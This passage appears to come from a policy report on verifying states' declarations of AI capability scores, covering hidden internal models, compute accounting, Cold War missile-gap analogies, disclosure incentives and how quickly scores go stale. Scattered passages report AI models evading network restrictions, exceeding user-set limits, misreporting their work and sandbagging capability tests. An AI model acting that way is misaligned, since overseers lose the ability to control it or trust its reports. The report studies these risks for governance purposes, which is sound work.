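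A declared AI score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a state declares that Model K repaired 62 percent of the programs under the common conditions, and a joint team repeats the test and gets the same result. If the state also has a Model L that repairs 85 percent, its declaration is correct but incomplete, and its rival will underestimate the state's capability.

When a state declares a score for "its most capable system", it also claims that none of its other systems is more capable. Testing Model K, the declared system, cannot confirm that claim. "Most capable" also has a clear meaning only for one task suite at a time, since Model L might repair more programs than Model K but know less biology. The two governments would also have to agree whether a half-trained model counts, and whether a state must answer for models that private companies own.

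*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to large-scale AI. For a declaration to be correct, the state must have trained and run its models as it says, and the models must have the properties it claims. For the declaration to be complete, the state's known data centres must have done no large undeclared work, and the state must have no large hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would violate whichever condition is hardest to check, so careful testing of the declared model cannot make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

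### Models the public could not use

According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026, days before it released GPT-6 Astra. It credited an internal model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported OpenAI's claim that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems in less than a month of training. If Washington had declared GPT-6 Astra the best American system at the end of September, its declaration would have been incomplete.

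Other governments knew about the stronger model only because OpenAI chose to publish its results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. A checked proof shows that the problem was solved, but not which model solved it or how much help it had. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results.

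OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found it better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model and planned to continue refining it.

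A different internal model evaded OpenAI's network restrictions during training on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models that month, and the one in the September incident may have been the mathematics model. A declaration covering only released products would have omitted both.

Claude Mythos Preview was publicly known, but only selected organisations could use it. A rival government could read AISI's results but could not run the model itself. Anthropic has continued to restrict its Mythos models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 is open only to customers such as organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes.

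The gap between public and internal models may grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future leading models inside the companies. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced such a policy. If they adopted one, foreign governments could no longer estimate how capable the best American systems are by testing American products.

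The American government could unintentionally submit an incomplete declaration, because the executive order of June 2026 asks for access to a model only before its release. A company that never planned to release a model might never offer it for testing.

### Confirming which model took the test

A state could test one model while its ministries used another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest confirming that the tested parameters are the same as those in training or in use. Inspectors could do this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files.

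A state could also give its rival the fingerprint of every model it finishes training, without names or scores. If a model's weights later became public, the rival could compute the fingerprint and look for it on the list. A missing entry would suggest an omission but not prove one, because the state could say that it had altered the model just before release. The method also fails for closed models, since outsiders never see the weights.

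Inspectors can also check a model's identity by replaying its outputs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. Inspectors who have the parameters, the prompt and the random numbers can repeat the calculation and should get the same text. A state could log its AI services' answers and let inspectors replay a random sample on a computer that both governments trust. If 5 percent of the logged answers came from Model L, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 99 percent of the time.

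Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change the rest of it. Inspectors replaying logged answers would have to control the hardware closely or accept any answer that the declared model could plausibly have given, and the second option would make a similar model harder to detect. They also cannot replay answers that a state leaves out of the log.

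Inspectors can also replay random segments of the declared training run to check whether the declared data and code turn one saved version of the model into the next. This would tie Model K to a particular run that used a particular amount of computing power. A state might forge records that pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

### Matching declared models to computing capacity

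Evidence about a declared Model K, however good, cannot rule out a more capable, undeclared Model L. But training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips for months, so a rival can look for undeclared training by trying to account for the chips. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Inspectors add up the computation in every declared use and compare the total with what the state's chips could have done.

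Suppose a state has 200,000 AI chips. In a year they can provide 200,000 × 365 = 73 million chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. The state declares a single large training run, for Model K, which used 60,000 chips for 100 days, or 6 million chip-days. It had enough capacity for twelve such runs. That is not suspicious in itself, because most of its chips may be answering users' questions. The state's declaration for the year looks like this:

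| Use | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Training Model K | 6 |
| Public AI services | 35 |
| Research experiments | 15 |
| Idle or under repair | 7 |
| Unexplained | 10 |
| Total capacity | 73 |

The unexplained computing would be enough for a training run two-thirds larger than Model K's. When the rival asks about it, the state says that it made a mistake and that public services used 45 million chip-days, which would account for the gap. Inspectors then replay a sample of the logged answers on the same type of chip and time them. If the answers take about 22 percent less computing than the state claims, public services needed only 35 million chip-days, and the other 10 million are unexplained again. The state might have used them to train Model L, or it might have run its services inefficiently.

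Measurement error limits this method even when declared use matches measured use. If inspectors can establish total use only to within 5 percent, they could miss 3.65 million chip-days, or about 60 percent of Model K's run. A secret team with training methods twice as efficient could use that much capacity to build a model at least as good as Model K. For the same reason, an honest state can't prove that it did nothing with the capacity inside the margin of error.

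The audit also depends on knowing that the state has 200,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while a state might train one model across many sites. Twelve sites with 5,000 chips each could provide the 60,000 chips used to train Model K, though slow connections between them would make training somewhat less efficient. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the agreement, some of which were smuggled.

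### Six ways to check, and which are ready

Baker and colleagues organise the possible evidence into six "layers". Each could in principle be used to check a whole declaration about large-scale AI, and a state that evaded one layer might still be detected through another.

| Layer | How it would work | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the code, data and models they ran | Tampering, or a manufacturer the rival does not trust | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable |
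| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Encryption, or traffic that the taps cannot reach | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the readings with the declared work and re-run parts of it | Forged records, or work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Technical problems remain |
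| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | A small, loyal team | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff who lie convincingly | Usable soon |
| Intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counter-intelligence | In use for other purposes |

The three technical layers are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared data centres almost immediately if the host let them in.

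One of their more practical suggestions is to limit the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a leading model across many groups. The 35 million chip-days for public services would then be hard to divert to a secret training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, a single group could still run or fine-tune a hidden model.

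### Staff and spies

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a hidden model in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 94 percent. For a team of 30, it would be about 26 percent. Real chances are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but a hidden model is still more likely to be reported when more people work on the project.

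Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims and meet inspectors regularly in person. In the example, an engineer who had worked on Model L could read the claim that Model K was the state's best system and tell an inspector in private that it was false. Employees who talked to inspectors would not stand out, because such meetings would be regular.

Employees of American companies discussed unreleased models with Mills even without a formal programme. Chinese employees would probably take a greater risk by talking to a foreign inspector, so Beijing could learn more from such a programme than Washington could. There may be fewer possible witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

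Intelligence agencies do not need the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a government that accuses its rival of hiding Model L may expose its source, much as American officials in the 1980s would have exposed theirs by listing the missile readings they were missing. Other countries would have to take the accusation on trust. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask or where to send inspectors than for proving in public that a declaration is incomplete.

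### Fine-tuned variants and secret military systems

Fine-tuning is much harder to detect than training from scratch. In Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review, it typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Even at 1 percent, fine-tuning Model K would take 60,000 chip-days, which 600 chips could supply in 100 days. The 3.65 million chip-days that inspectors might miss would be enough for about 60 such projects. Developers now use more computing power for fine-tuning, but a narrow specialisation can still require little.

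Baker and colleagues exclude work on this scale from most of their analysis. Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which discusses a proposed security processor that would monitor AI chips. A state would have to tamper with many chips to break rules on developing models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning. Tampering with a single chip might be enough to steal a powerful model from the monitored system.

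A military could copy Model K, remove its safeguards and train it on secret software vulnerabilities. The state would then have a much better system for network attacks, but Model K's declared score would still be correct and compute accounting would probably find nothing wrong. Every method of checking would work poorly if the state kept the system on a few hundred chips at a closed base, where a small team with security clearances knew about it and no public users saw its answers.

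The best-effort test in the sample declaration would reduce this problem. If the testers fine-tuned Model K on network attacks before scoring it, the score would reflect some of the capability the military could add, but not the gains from its secret data. A state would also be reluctant to show a rival how well its model attacks networks.

A state could also declare how good its base models are, since every fine-tuned variant starts from one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict the next token in unseen text. On OpenAI's main test, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing important mathematical results after an upgrade, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.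 In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, called this score a good candidate for one of several measures.

If two governments exchanged such figures for every large training run, each would know roughly how strong a base model the other's military could start from, without having to find every variant. They would need to use the same text and allow for differences in how models divide it into tokens. The figures are a poor guide to narrow skills that come from later training, and they would not reveal a base model that a state left out.

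Some military systems would have to stay outside any declaration. Inspectors could still count the chips going into a closed base and treat all of them as unexplained capacity. A base with 5,000 chips has about 1.8 million chip-days a year, enough for a training run 30 percent as large as Model K's. The declaration could describe Model K as the state's most capable civilian system and list the base's chips separately. A rival state would have a rough limit on how large a model the base could have trained from scratch, though it would not know what the military had built.

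## Reasons to overstate or understate a declared score

A state that declares Model K and hides a stronger Model L understates what it can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev overstated what his country could do in February 1959, when he announced that it had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". American analysts argued for years over whether the Soviet Union had about a dozen of these missiles or several hundred. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, it had four. A government could have good reasons to overstate or understate an AI score, and its rival would have to guess which it had done.

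### What a state gains from each direction

A state that overstates its score may deter an attack, because a rival that expects its power grid to fail in a conflict has more reason to avoid one. It may also attract investors and allies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that people and societies side with likely winners, so a display of strength can help build a coalition. Late in the Cold War, Soviet warships looked stronger than American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on the upper decks, while American ships stored their better missiles inside the hull. In negotiations, a state that appears to be ahead can ask for more in return for slowing down. An exaggerated claim may also waste a rival's money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can release information to provoke competitors into paying for defences against something they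 only partly understand.

A state that understates its score is a less obvious target for limits, and its rival may feel less urgency about its own AI programme. Understating can also keep an advantage secret for use in a war. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because it feared Moscow would make them quieter. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), a spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the Americans took years to recover part of the advantage they had lost.

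Green and Long suggest that a government ask two questions before revealing a military capability: whether it has other ways to achieve the same effect, and how easily the rival could counter it. East German intelligence reported an American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military communications. The capability would have been hard to replace and easy to counter, so the United States had strong reason to hide it. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their communications quickly.

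Green and Long found in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond. If AI follows that pattern, states would declare the scores of general-purpose models, which a successor can replace within months. They would conceal a specialised system that depends on a few unpatched flaws in a rival's networks, even though the rival would worry more about that system.

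A score has an advantage over a demonstration of the weapon itself because it can reveal an effect without revealing the mechanism. A state can declare that its model completed 20 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones without naming a weakness in any real network. The United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about how. Other states may not believe a claim without proof, however, so a state that wanted to deter them would probably need witnesses.

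### The bomber and missile gaps

The Soviet Union showed its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display in 1955. Ten aircraft, probably every Bison in existence, apparently flew past the reviewing stand several times in different formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that analysts then allowed for aircraft under repair and concluded that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. American intelligence overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap.

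The missile gap followed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite. Soviet leaders then made claims that went far beyond these achievements, and some Americans believed them. An essay by Parkinson and Potter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, describes a June 1959 paper in which the agency's analysts accepted the unsupported Soviet claim of mass production as fact.

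Estimates of the Soviet force varied enormously, as these figures for 1961 show:

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, made in 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy, made in 1960 | about 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent from that estimate | about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 |

Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles did him little good. It helped to frighten the United States, which started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet launches of 1957. By 1961, and probably by 1959, the Americans had more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union. American intelligence discovered this in the summer of 1961, just as the Berlin crisis was becoming most dangerous, so the bluff failed when Khrushchev most needed it. The real missile test and satellite launch would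 have alarmed Washington anyway, and nobody can say how much of the American build-up the boasts caused. Still, a state that exaggerates its AI scores runs the same risk of prompting a richer rival to speed up.

Soviet claims were only one cause of the problem. Bird and Bird also list Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence and biased American analysis. An honest Soviet declaration of four missiles might not have convinced the US Air Force, which was already rejecting lower figures from its own government's analysts.

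### Whether silence gives a state away

In separate 1981 papers, Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) and Sanford Grossman showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will disclose it voluntarily, because buyers treat silence as bad news. This argument, which economists call unraveling, seems to make hiding pointless.

Suppose a state's best model would score 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent on a test, and its rival considers all five equally likely. The state wants to look strong. It can prove its true score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

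1. If the rival learned nothing from silence, it would guess the average, 50. A state with 70 or 90 would do better by disclosing.
2. Silence would then mean 10, 30 or 50, which average 30. A state with 50 would disclose.
3. Silence would now mean 10 or 30, which average 20. A state with 30 would disclose.
4. Only a state with 10 would have no reason to disclose, so the rival would know its score too.

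Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for this result. The seller must always have the information, with buyers knowing that it does, and disclosure must cost nothing. Neither condition holds between states.

A government may not have tested its best model, or may plausibly claim that it hasn't. If the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state has no score, silence is much less damaging. Untested states would average 50 if tested, so a rival that also expects states with 10 and 30 to stay quiet would guess about 41 for a silent state. A state with 50 would still disclose, but states with 10 and 30 would not, so the unraveling stops before it reaches them.

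Disclosure also harms a state if the score or the test conditions help a rival. If that harm were equivalent to losing 15 points, a state with a score of 30 would again stay silent, because proving its score would gain it only 10.

The argument depends even more on the assumption that every state wants to look strong. Suppose half of states want to look weak, and the rival cannot tell which ones. If the rival guesses 50 for a silent state, states that want to look strong still disclose a 70 or a 90 and hide a 10 or a 30, while states that want to look weak do the opposite. The silent states' scores still average 50, so the rival learns nothing from silence.

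*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites research finding that the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Restaurants rated somewhat lower did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A state that everyone already considers the leader in AI may likewise see little point in proving it.

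*Voluntary disclosure and risk sharing* (Suijs, 2001) presents a model in which a firm that does not know how investors will respond may disclose relatively bad news and withhold relatively good news, the reverse of the usual pattern. A government faces a similar uncertainty. If China declared a high score, the United States might conclude that its restrictions on chip sales were failing and drop them, or it might tighten them.

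### Faking a high score and faking a low one

In the example, a state that wants to look weak can prove that its score is 10. In reality it can't, because a score only shows that a model can do at least that well, and the state may not have tried to get a higher one.

Suppose a joint team watches Model K attempt software problems that its developers have never seen. The model has to solve them to get a high score. The host could try to cheat with secret human help or by finding the hidden checks, but witnesses can cut the network connection, control the questions and read the transcripts. The host could also present a copy of a foreign model as its own. It would be lying about who built the model, but the state would still have the ability it had shown.

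A low score is much easier to produce than a high one. The host can bring an older version of the model, leave its safeguards on or choose a poor harness. Agreed test conditions would prevent some of this, but the host can also tamper with the model before the witnesses arrive. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a developer could train a system to do badly on capability tests. Witnesses would then see the model make mistakes that look genuine, even under fair conditions.

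A model might also underperform in a test without its owner's knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the word "sandbagging" for a model that does this deliberately, often to avoid additional oversight. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes preventing sandbagging as an open research problem and notes that researchers disagree on which measures would be enough if a very capable system were willing to sandbag. An honest government could therefore declare a falsely low score without knowing it.

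The difference affects how much a rival can learn. Suppose the rival thinks the state's best model is equally likely to solve 80 percent of a suite or only 20 percent. If witnesses see a score of 80, the question is settled. If they see 20, what the rival can conclude depends on how often a strong state would fake a low score. If it would do so half the time, the chance that the state is really weak rises only from 50 to 67 percent. If it would always do so, the chance stays at 50 percent and the rival learns nothing from the test.

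A witnessed score can support the claim that a system is at least as strong as the score indicates, but not the claim that it is no stronger. Even honest testers tend to underestimate a system for technical reasons, and a motive to look weak makes a low score even less believable.

American intelligence had the same difficulty with missiles. A photograph could prove that a launch site existed, but to show that there was no large Soviet force, analysts had to see every place a site could be, which Bird and Bird call proving a negative. Satellites made this possible. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by American U-2 spy planes. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet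 Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of that month's joint estimate. The estimate's upper figure of 25 launchers, which allowed for sites they had not found, was six times too high.

Satellites cannot photograph a model, and the closest substitute, chip accounting, would miss a model that a state had fine-tuned on a few hundred chips.

### Reassurance and limits

A rival that fears a state's AI wants assurance that the AI is no stronger than declared. A declared score is badly suited to giving that assurance, and therefore to building confidence. It works better for deterrence, where the state wants its rival to believe that it is strong.

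A state's best witnessed score is a lower limit on its capability. If a rival is sure that the state wants to look as strong as possible, the score is also a rough upper limit, because the state would have shown more if it could. If Khrushchev had invited American officers to inspect all his missiles in 1959 and shown them four, they could have been fairly sure that he did not have 200. A rival would rarely be so sure of a state's motive with AI, especially on tests of network attacks or biological weapons, where a high score could bring sanctions or restrictions.

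A state could also make a low score more convincing by using the rival's testers as the second team that tries to get a higher one. If they failed, that would be better evidence than anything the state's own testers reported, but they would need close access to the model.

A limit on capability has the same weakness. Suppose a treaty banned any system that completes more than 16 steps of The Last Ones, and a state presented a system that completes 10. The state might have complied, or it might have presented a weakened copy. If the state later published a model and foreign testers got it to complete 20 steps, they would have proved a violation. Scores can therefore be used to prove that a state broke a capability limit, but not that it complied. Negotiators who wanted a verifiable ceiling would do better to limit chips or training runs, which inspectors might be able to count.

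Scores are more useful where a treaty sets a minimum. Two nuclear powers might require any AI system that assists with early warning to recognise at least 99 percent of simulated false alarms. A state can't easily fake a high score on that test, and its rival wants the score to be high. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system in service was the one they had tested.

### Governments, companies and testers

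So far this section has treated the state as having a single motive. In practice, a company builds the model, an institute tests it and a government declares the result, and each may prefer a different score. The motives below are inferred from each body's interests, not from records of how it has behaved.

| | Why it might want a higher score | Why it might want a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Deterrence, allies, a stronger bargaining position | Avoiding limits, not provoking a rival, keeping an advantage secret |
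| AI company | Investors, customers and recruits | Avoiding regulation and delays to a release |
| Testing body | Proof of its skill, a larger budget if it finds dangers | Keeping the companies' cooperation, not alarming its own government |

A company may want to overstate its scores on some tests and understate them on others. It can advertise a high score in mathematics or programming, while a high score for help with biological weapons may bring new rules. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions the incentive to look less capable on dangerous-capability tests. Companies do not always follow this incentive. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities, though a company might also see some commercial value in being known for building the most powerful system.

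A testing body that depends on voluntary access, as AISI and CAISI do, has reason not to embarrass the companies that grant it access. When it tests a foreign model, it faces suspicion of understating the model's capabilities, as CAISI did when it estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek than DeepSeek itself had.

These motives can make an honest government's declaration false. Suppose a company gives its national institute a version of Model K with some safeguards still active, and the institute, short of time, measures 62 percent. The government declares 62 in good faith. A year later its rival learns that the company had measured 78 before the declaration, and accuses the government of lying. The government might reduce this risk by requiring companies to hand over their internal results, so that the institute could ask about any large difference. But a government that wanted to understate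 its score could ignore such a gap and blame the company if anyone found out.

The receiving government has divided interests too. In 1960 the highest estimate of Soviet missiles came from the US Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy gave much lower figures. An agency that wants money for AI could treat a rival's high score as proof of danger and a low one as proof of concealment. Washington eventually addressed the problem with the missile estimates partly by giving more responsibility to the CIA, which had no missile force of its own to fund. The CIA had previously had to leave military intelligence largely to the armed services, but new directives broadened its role after its analysis helped correct the bomber and missile gaps.

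## How quickly a declared score goes out of date

A government can honestly declare its best system's score in January and have a much stronger system by June. A rival that still relies on the January score will underestimate the new system. The size of the error depends on how fast AI improves, which researchers measure with time horizons and general capability indices.

### A formula for time horizons

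Suppose the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every *T* months. If a state declared its horizon *a* months ago and has kept pace since, then

current horizon ÷ declared horizon = 2^(a/T)

From METR's data, AISI estimates that the 80 percent horizon doubles every 4.2 months, or every 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. If it doubles every 4 months, a declared score is too low by a factor of about 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year. A state that declared a horizon of 10 hours would have reached about 28 hours after six months and 80 hours after a year.

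The doubling times that METR published for the 50 percent horizon in January 2026 depend on where the trend starts:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Error after six months | Error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.2 times | 17 times |

The trends that start later are probably better guides to the near future, but they rest on fewer models. Even for the trend since 2023, METR's range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time means that a year-old score could be too low by a factor of 5 to 11. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the same data, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) takes up a large share of computing budgets.

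AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months with the larger one.

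A rival can use the formula to update a declared score without asking for a new declaration. For a 10-hour horizon declared six months ago, METR's slowest and fastest growth rates give a current horizon of between 19 and 42 hours. The rival cannot calculate whether the state has kept to the trend, so it would need a new declaration mainly to learn that.

### Where the measurements become unreliable

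The formula soon gives horizons longer than testers can measure. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). With a four-month doubling time, a 10-hour horizon would pass 16 hours in less than three months. Longer tasks would raise that limit but add their own uncertainty. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

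Measurements of shorter horizons can also be wrong. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR also suspected that errors in the human task times inflate the best models' horizons, and that correcting them would cut those horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any cut from 0 to 60 percent. At four months per doubling, a 30 percent cut equals about two months of progress. Two governments that exchanged horizons every month would therefore learn little from one report to the next.

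### The same calculation for an index

On a general capability index, progress adds points instead of multiplying the score. Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so

current index − declared index = 15 × a/12

At 15 points a year, a declared score would be 7.5 points too low after six months. Epoch AI later put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

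The record of released models fits this fairly well. A US declaration of the best American score on 1 September 2025 would have given 150, for GPT-5. A year later the best score in the same table was 162.5, so the declaration would have been 12.5 points too low. But progress came in steps. A declaration of 156.2 on 1 March 2026 would have been out of date four days later, when OpenAI released a model that scored 158.6.

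A percentage score also goes out of date, but at an uneven rate. If the suite of faulty programs has a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula, a model 7.5 index points better than the one that repaired 62 percent would repair about 78 percent, and one 15 points better about 88 percent. After another year of progress at that pace, the score would be about 97 percent, leaving the suite little room to measure further improvement.

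### New models and improved old ones

A declared score can go out of date because the state builds a new model or an existing model improves. AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours, though the online summary of its earlier results gives 14.

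In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, a new model, finished in 3 of 10. The best result that month therefore came from a revised version of a model AISI had already tested.

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint was more capable. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18 percent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, so it probably was more capable.

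A model can also improve while its parameters stay the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains". They come from spending more computing power on each task, from better tools and harnesses, or from restricted assets such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues point out that once people know how to build a harness, the method spreads freely. One published harness could make many declared scores out of date on the same day, including those of models that have not changed for a year. Falling prices have a similar effect, because a token budget that only a government would pay for this year may be cheap next year.

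Non-model gains have limits. Many of the best-known examples used models already among the strongest, which suggests that the underlying model still restricts what a harness can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as widely available systems improve. A declared list of models and their cryptographic fingerprints would show a new model or checkpoint but not a better harness. Fingerprints would also become less useful if developers learned to build models that keep learning in use, since the parameters would change constantly. Most current language models do not learn in use, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

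According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. A state that replaced an old declaration with its newest model's scores could understate its capabilities, so it should keep the best result for each suite, whichever model achieved it.

### How often states report under existing agreements

Arms-control agreements use several reporting rhythms. The table shows how far a declared AI score could fall behind before the next report, assuming a four-month doubling time and 15 index points a year:

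| Rhythm | Existing example | Largest error in a time horizon | Largest error in an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Biological Weapons Convention forms, Vienna Document military data | 8 times | 15 points |
| Every six months | New START totals | 2.8 times | 7.5 points |
| Within five days of a change | New START notifications | 3 percent | 0.2 points |

The twice-yearly totals were a small part of the information exchanged under New START. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first 11 months, or about five a day, on matters such as missile movements. Yearly reports were frequent enough for the Vienna Document because armies change slowly. In AI, seven models in turn took the top place on Epoch's index in the eight months from October 2025 to June 2026, starting with Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor and ending with Claude Fable 5.

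However, a state cannot produce a good AI score in five days. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take a day, but broken tasks, restarts and checks for cheating stretch the work to at least one or two weeks. Publication can take longer. According to METR's update log and Epoch's release dates, METR published a time horizon 15 days after release for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77 days after release for Gemini 3 Pro. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about half in 77 days.

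Two governments could set separate deadlines for announcing a new model and declaring its score. A state might announce within five days that it had a new best model and declare the score within 60. START similarly allowed 65 days for sending telemetry tapes after a missile flight that both sides had already seen.

### Calendar reports and triggers

Reporting on fixed dates is simple, and the timing of a report reveals nothing. The reports also include improvements to old models if the rules require testers to rerun them with the best harness then available. But a declared score can go out of date between reports. On Epoch's figures, American reports every 1 September and 1 March from 2025 would have been at most about 6 points too low, compared with 12.5 for a yearly report.

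Triggered reports would close that gap, but the trigger has to be selective. Epoch's table contains 13 American models released in June and July 2026, and only Claude Fable 5 set a new record. A duty to report every new model would have produced 12 other reports alongside the one that mattered. A duty to report every record would be better, although it would still cover small gains such as GPT-5 Pro's record in October 2025, which was only 0.3 points above GPT-5.

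A jump in score is a more useful trigger if it exceeds the measurement error. METR warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. If the time horizon doubles every four months, those gains amount to two weeks and one month of progress. A doubling of the time horizon or a rise of 5 points on the index would be a safer threshold.

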